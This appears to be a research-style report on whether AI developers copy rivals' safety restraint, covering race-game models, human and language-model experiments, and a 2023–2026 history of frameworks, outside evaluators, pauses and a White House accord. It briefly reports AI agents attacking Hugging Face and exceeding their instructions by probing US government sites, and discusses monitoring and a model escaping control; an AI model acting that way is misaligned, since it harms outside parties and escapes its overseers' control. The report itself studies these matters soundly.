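In a long race, the benefits in each round matter more than the prize, and copying works much better. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance that anyone discovers unsafe work, teams that always play Safe compete successfully with Unsafe ones only if the risk is above 64 percent, while copiers need a risk of only 25 percent. The 25 percent figure depends on the generous assumption that a copier runs no risk of a setback even while it plays Unsafe. The threshold would be 50 percent if the copier ran the same risk as its rival, or if one team's setback ruined both.

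With three or more teams, a copier plays Safe only if every other team did so in the last round. A single team playing Unsafe can therefore lead all the copiers to play Unsafe. But if they are all playing Unsafe and one returns to Safe, the others continue playing Unsafe because each still sees another team doing so.

### Well-connected players

Every team in that population is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead put players in networks where they compete with and imitate only their neighbors. On a regular grid, the results hardly changed. When a few players had many links and most had few, Unsafe play became much less common in the short races where everyone would gain from safety.

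Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some of the best-connected players permanently Safe. In long races, converting only the best-connected player, 0.1 percent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone else Safe.

This influence comes from commercial success. A well-connected player takes part in many races at once and its winnings add up, so its neighbors tend to imitate it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of links, most of this influence disappeared. They also left out conditional players, which respond to a rival's last move.

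The leading AI developers all compete with one another, so they resemble the fully connected population more than a network with a few hubs. A developer could still have this kind of influence if it was more profitable than its rivals and they attributed its success to its safety policy.

### People playing the race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game in pairs, each player representing a company. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average length was nine rounds.

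An Unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one. It also paid more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Losers kept what they had earned.

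The table shows what a player could expect from playing the same move every round, and how often people played Unsafe after the first round.

| Risk cap (percent) | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe moves observed (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64 |
| 60 | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56 |
| 90 | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56 |

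If these were the only two strategies, a player would do best to match the rival at either of the higher caps. But players could also play Unsafe just once. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move is enough to win, and at the 60 percent cap it raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 103. Players therefore have an incentive to play Unsafe even when it would be disastrous for both to do so in every round.

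People were no more careful under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that they would be. People did take significantly more risks under the 10 percent cap, which the researchers added later. A player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict Unsafe play.

The paper's main findings come from analyses that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, so they need confirmation in a new experiment. The strongest is that players were more likely to play Unsafe after a rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high as after a rival's Safe move, controlling for the player's own last move and position in the race. A player with a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have about a 70 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

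Some of this may not be a response to the rival, because two players in the same race share a history and some pairs are more reckless than others throughout. When a further analysis allows for these differences between pairs, the odds ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.3 in comparable versions of the two analyses, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). That correction could also remove too much of the effect, because a pair's overall recklessness partly reflects how its members responded to each other. An experiment that assigned the rival's moves at random would give a clearer answer.

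The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates are that a larger lead slightly raised the odds of another Unsafe move. A simpler analysis that doesn't separate these situations finds no clear effect, and it also estimates that leaders take slightly more risks.

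In this game, a setback hurts only the winner who took the risks. A player gains no protection from a rival's caution and may even be safer coming second. The experiment can show whether people match a competitor's behavior, but not whether a shared danger makes them more willing to hold back together.

### Language models playing the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game, each against copies of itself. The table compares them with the human players. The last column shows how much a rival's last move contributes to a statistical prediction of a player's next choice, relative to four other factors such as the risk cap and the player's position.

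| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds (percent) | Weight of the rival's last move (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 | 7 |
| People | 56 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83 | 7 |

GPT-5.4-nano and the human players played Unsafe at nearly the same rate, but only the people seemed to respond much to their rivals. Individual people also differed far more from one another than repeated runs of a single model usually did.

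The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. The model played Unsafe almost every time under the 10 percent cap and almost never under the 90 percent cap. Because it played against a copy of itself, its opponent's last move mostly indicated which cap applied. Playing against copies could inflate the figures for other models too.

Pham and colleagues extended the game to three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. In this table, the rates for the two-company game come from separate runs and cover only the first five rounds.

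| Companies | Each company's payoff per round if all play Safe | Unsafe moves, GPT-5-nano (percent) | Unsafe moves, GPT-5.4-nano (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 17 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 16 | 84 |
| 4 | 0 | 27 | 87 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 22 | 84 |

Neither model becomes steadily more reckless as the group grows from three to five. The comparison can't isolate the effect of group size, though, because more companies share the same benefit while each still pays the full cost of safety. With five companies, playing Safe together loses money in every round. The instructions also get longer as companies are added, and each model played only 30 races at each of the three larger sizes.

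In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. The pattern reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as fairly or very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

The models also may not have understood the game well. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. The models' choices in the game are therefore poor evidence of how a company would act, even if its executives asked a language model for advice, because the wording of the question could determine the answer.

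### One steady contributor in a group

In the race game, when one player wins, the other loses. Public goods games, which have no prize for winning, test whether people will pay for something that benefits their whole group, as safety research can.

Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors*, studied people who contribute in every round whatever the others do. They first reanalyzed an experiment in which groups of four played six rounds. In each round, members could keep 60 cents or spend it on a contribution that paid 40 cents to everyone in the group, including the contributor. Contributing therefore cost a person a net 20 cents and gave the other three 40 cents each.

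Nine of the 35 groups had at least one steady contributor. Over the last four rounds, the other members of those groups contributed 1.96 times on average, compared with 1.34 times in groups without one. The steady contributors earned $7.45, less than their groupmates' $8.08 but more than the $5.93 people earned in the remaining groups.

That comparison doesn't prove that the contributors caused the difference, because people may keep contributing when their groupmates are generous. Weber and Murnighan ran further experiments in which they controlled which groups had a steady contributor. The groups with one again gave more, and according to Kellogg Insight's *Consistent Contributors*, steady contributors influenced competitive people as well as cooperative ones. A smaller experiment with 108 participants, *Ripples in the pond*, found that people grouped with a steady contributor cooperated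 about 16 percent more than others.

Steady cooperation seems to work worse in pairs than in small groups. In older two-person experiments that Weber and Murnighan review, people often exploited a partner once they realized the partner would cooperate whatever they did. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do the same when the hazard is moderate. Weber and Murnighan suggest that in a larger group it is less obvious whom to reward or punish, so people look for a norm, and one member's consistent behavior can provide it.

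A cooperative player may influence only its direct partners. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed 24 players in networks and planted some who always contributed the maximum. According to *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, the planted players' partners contributed more, but the partners' own partners did not. That limit matters less for the leading AI developers, who can all observe one another directly.

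### How far the results apply to company leaders

None of these experiments involved chief executives or boards. The participants in the race game were mostly strangers playing for a few pounds, with two minutes for each decision and no way to talk to each other. An AI company's leaders have months to decide and can negotiate with rivals. They also have to persuade directors and investors, who may want to move as fast as a competitor even if the chief executive would rather match its caution.

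The size of the stakes could change the result in either direction. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, people played eight versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved after seeing the other's choice. Most changed their strategy between versions. They were more likely to return cooperation when they would gain less by defecting, and when defecting would harm the other player more. A very valuable lead in AI should therefore make executives less willing to return a rival's restraint, but they might be more willing if failing to do so would seriously harm that rival.

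The players also knew far more about their rival than real developers do. After every round, they saw what the rival had chosen, how far ahead it was and how much risk it had built up. A company that learns of a rival's restraint late, or doubts that the restraint is real, would probably respond less to it.

A Safe move in the race game costs money and slows the player down, but a developer can do either without the other. The experiment therefore can't show whether people were matching their rival's care or its speed. If they were mainly trying not to be left behind, rivals might not respond at all to a developer that spent more on safety without slowing down.

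The public goods games used groups about as large as the set of leading AI developers, so their group size makes them more relevant than the two-player race. But those games aren't contests, so a steady contributor can't fall behind and groupmates can't win a prize by exploiting its generosity. The results are therefore better evidence about sharing safety research than about slowing down. To test the effect of restraint, researchers would need to plant a player who always chooses Safe in a race between three or more people who share the danger.

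## What rivals did when one developer moved first, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI developers have had several chances to respond when a competitor moved first on safety. Unlike the experiments, these episodes involved real executives and a great deal of money, but they are harder to interpret because competitors face the same regulators and investors and hear the same bad news. If two companies announce similar policies a few months apart, the second may have copied the first, or both may have reacted to the same event. Copying is the better explanation if the second policy repeats detailed choices the first company made and the second company had no other pressing reason to act.

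### Written safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, an idea taken from biosafety rules in American laboratories. A model belongs at level 3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, Anthropic had to strengthen its security and block dangerous answers once a model reached that level. If it couldn't do this immediately, it had to weaken the model deliberately or postpone its release.

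OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework five months after that. The table compares the first versions. Effective computing power is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| Company and date | What the company tests for | When it repeats the tests | What it does if safeguards aren't ready |
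|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Capabilities that define the next AI Safety Level | At every fourfold increase in effective computing power | Pauses training or holds back the release |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Risk in four categories, scored from low to critical | At every twofold increase | Doesn't release a model with a high score or develop one with a critical score further |
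| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Critical capability levels in four areas | At every sixfold increase | Puts development or release on hold, or adds other precautions |

All three companies promised to look for specific dangerous capabilities and match them with safeguards, but their commitments differed enough to show that OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't simply copy Anthropic's text. OpenAI promised to test at smaller intervals than Anthropic, while Google DeepMind tested at larger ones. Google DeepMind also left itself an alternative to stopping and planned to have its framework in operation only by early 2025.

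Anthropic's example wasn't the only reason for these frameworks. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, seven companies, including all three of these developers or their parents, made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford said it wasn't clear whether companies would have taken the same measures without the commitments. In autumn 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI announced the team responsible for its framework in late October, just before the summit. METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on its policy and was encouraging other developers to write similar ones.

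Governments had an even clearer role in the frameworks that followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published frameworks or drafts that February.

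The most plausible account is that Anthropic and METR supplied much of the design for the safety frameworks, while governments got most companies to adopt them and determined when. GovAI's count of 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic therefore overstates the effect of Anthropic's example alone. But companies might have responded to government requests with much vaguer safety policies if no developer had already written one with capability thresholds.

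Government pressure can also disappear. After the 2024 presidential election, a reporter asked 16 companies whether they would keep the commitments they had made to the Biden administration. Only a handful said publicly that they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which doesn't mean they had abandoned their commitments.

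Anthropic's policy had some effect on a release under competitive pressure. In February 2025, its safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the launch for further tests, even though competitors were rushing out models and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Rivals had nothing to respond to, because the delay was so short and became widely known only months later.

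### Clauses that let safeguards fall

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

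Anthropic had written such a clause before OpenAI did. In October 2024, it added a note to its policy allowing it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Within six months, all three leading developers had made some of their safeguards conditional on those of their rivals.

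These clauses make safeguards strategic complements, mainly in the downward direction, so weaker safeguards at one developer encourage weaker safeguards at others. The reasoning behind the clauses applies when the danger depends on the least safe developer. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, another company achieves little by refusing the same help. The reasoning doesn't apply when each developer adds separately to the danger, as with the risk that a model escapes its developer's control.

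A clause shows how a company expects to respond, but it doesn't show that a rival has already changed its behavior. Anthropic's 2026 policy revision is stronger evidence because the company gave up a commitment. The original policy required a pause regardless of what other developers did. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whose criticism Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that the third version abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk.

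TIME reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay development if it considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. So a rival's safety efforts can raise Anthropic's standards, but Anthropic no longer has to stop while others overtake it.

An Anthropic executive defended the change by pointing to competitors' progress, which makes this the clearest case of a developer citing its rivals as a reason to alter a safety commitment. But the executive's statement doesn't prove that rivals caused the change. Anthropic would have faced inconclusive capability tests even without rivals, and a company that wants to escape a burdensome promise has an obvious motive to blame the competition.

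### Six months of incidents and promises

Most of the developers' public statements about slowing down came in a few weeks of 2026, after a series of security incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI halts some work |
| July 28 | More than 1,100 AI company employees call for tools to pace automated AI development |
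| August 18 | News that OpenAI has slowed its training |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly explains his resignation from Anthropic |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower progress; Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree |
| September 26 | News that OpenAI has paused training of its latest models |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces that METR's staff have employee-level access |
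| November 16 | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors |
| November 30 | Amodei announces a delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run |

In their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort. Amodei borrowed the letter's title for his essay. The employees had made the case before him, but he was the first leader of a frontier developer to set out a detailed plan that September.

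The other leaders responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that Amodei was right. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis endorsed the general direction at 7 p.m. Musk's support was the most surprising because he had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown.

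Hassabis and Musk agreed quickly, but neither man's reported statement included a promise about his own company, and Hassabis wrote that the details still needed work. Altman went further, calling embedded evaluators a great idea and saying OpenAI would introduce them too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He also said that progress should be slower than it could be, but would still be rapid, and that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

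All four men had reasons to speak regardless of what the others did. The attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the whole industry, and Amodei said that it and AI's growing ability to speed up its own development had convinced him. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

Coxon resigned four days before the essay, which added to the pressure. He had worked on pretraining at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he wrote that neither was acting responsibly. His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and members of Congress were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

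Critics offered a commercial explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. The White House adviser David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead, as Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. A commercial motive could explain why the leaders supported common limits, but not why any of them would slow down alone.

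Sacks also proposed a simple test. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

### Outside evaluators

In September, Anthropic promised to do only one thing alone, which was to admit outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this let others check Anthropic's work but didn't slow it down. Amodei's plan gave evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and direct access to staff. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company could remove sensitive information.

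Anthropic began to carry this out 33 days after the essay, and OpenAI signed its agreements 32 days later. The programs have similar names but different terms. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with that of Apollo Research, another evaluation group, at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
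| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

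The details for Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations. It gave its other evaluators stricter terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

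OpenAI's program is further from what Altman promised. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

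METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than what METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz judges that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

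The best evidence that Anthropic's promise caused OpenAI's program is that Altman adopted Amodei's specific proposal on the day it appeared. The Hugging Face attack was a reason to let outsiders in, but it didn't require giving them the kind of access employees have.

There are also reasons to doubt it. OpenAI had some experience of outside review before Amodei made his promise, because it had let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spend six days on site that summer investigating the attack. When OpenAI announced its November program, it cited its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it didn't mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The lawsuit can't easily explain the agreements, which must have taken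 more than a few days to negotiate, but OpenAI had known for months that it was under scrutiny.

Anthropic's promise probably affected the form of OpenAI's program and may have made it start sooner. The incidents and the accord could well have led OpenAI to hire outside assessors anyway.

### Which developers slowed down

OpenAI slowed its training before Amodei asked any developer to do so. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it ran smaller tests. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

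OpenAI said that tighter security had caused significant expense and delays to its frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its new monitoring system adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. OpenAI's stated reasons for these measures were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework. It did not cite a rival's example as a reason.

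OpenAI's September pause also came hours after it disclosed that its own agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Altman had endorsed a slower pace two weeks before the pause, so his agreement with Amodei may have made the decision easier. But OpenAI had responded to the July incident in the same way without such an agreement.

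Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's pretraining on November 30 and said it was meant to improve security and alignment. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its stock market prospectus on October 26, where it said the reason was to protect the model from theft. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models in November.

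By December, both companies that Sacks had challenged to slow down had voluntarily held back some training. That is more restraint than a purely cynical reading of their September statements would predict. It's weak evidence that either company was responding to the other, because each cited problems with its own models or security. Outsiders also can't tell how much either company slowed overall.

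On December 1, Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether others would join them, which was still unclear. Rivals had had only a day to respond to the announcement, though they could have read about the delay in the prospectus five weeks earlier.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence spread one part of Amodei's plan to companies that had promised little or nothing in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists those who signed on September 29: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

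- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into outside systems.
- **An internal oversight team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The outsider makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

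The outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluator, but the accord doesn't require employee-like access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method either. In 17 days, the idea had gone from one company's promise to a much less demanding commitment by six.

It's hard to know how much of this Anthropic caused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the accord advocated steps similar to his own. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) links the expansion of outside evaluation at both Anthropic and OpenAI to the summer's incidents, and three of the signatories had disclosed incidents of their own. The president's invitation was also a strong reason to sign, since the accord required so little of signatories.

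The accord imposes no legal requirements or penalties. President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. He had told reporters a few days earlier that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Gan concludes that the accord wouldn't slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed and each developer would still gain as much from going faster.

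Most of the work was still to be done in early December. CNA reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that the companies agreed at a December 3 meeting to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the board committees will aim to meet by then.

### Cheap promises and costly restraint

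Rivals have copied safety frameworks, outside evaluation and public statements of support more readily than delays. They tended to adopt the parts of another company's move that left them free to compete. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November, Anthropic matched the disclosure but did not adopt the proposed limit.

Amodei argues that imitation is stronger than it looks from outside. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei has seen this process himself, but he names no practice or company, so readers can't check his account. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices because they think it will help them get the job, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much researchers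 care.

There is less evidence that rivals wait when a developer holds back. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a lead of several months. That lead could have shrunk only if competitors kept advancing. They may still have slowed a little in response, as Gan's model predicts for some prizes, but not enough to preserve Anthropic's full lead.

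The comparison between easy and demanding acts isn't entirely fair. A company can endorse an essay in an hour, but reorganizing its training takes months, and outsiders may never learn about it. The demanding acts are also few, and most followed incidents at the company that took them. No frontier developer has tried a long pause that rivals could verify and that had no other obvious cause, so these episodes can't show how a rival would respond to one.

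A promise that is easy to copy can require sacrifices later. OpenAI gave up little when it wrote its Preparedness Framework in 2023, since its models were far from the critical level. In August 2026, it held back training partly because of evidence that Astra might reach that level. If Anthropic's policy influenced the design of OpenAI's framework, it may have contributed to this restraint almost three years later, by which time Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause alone.
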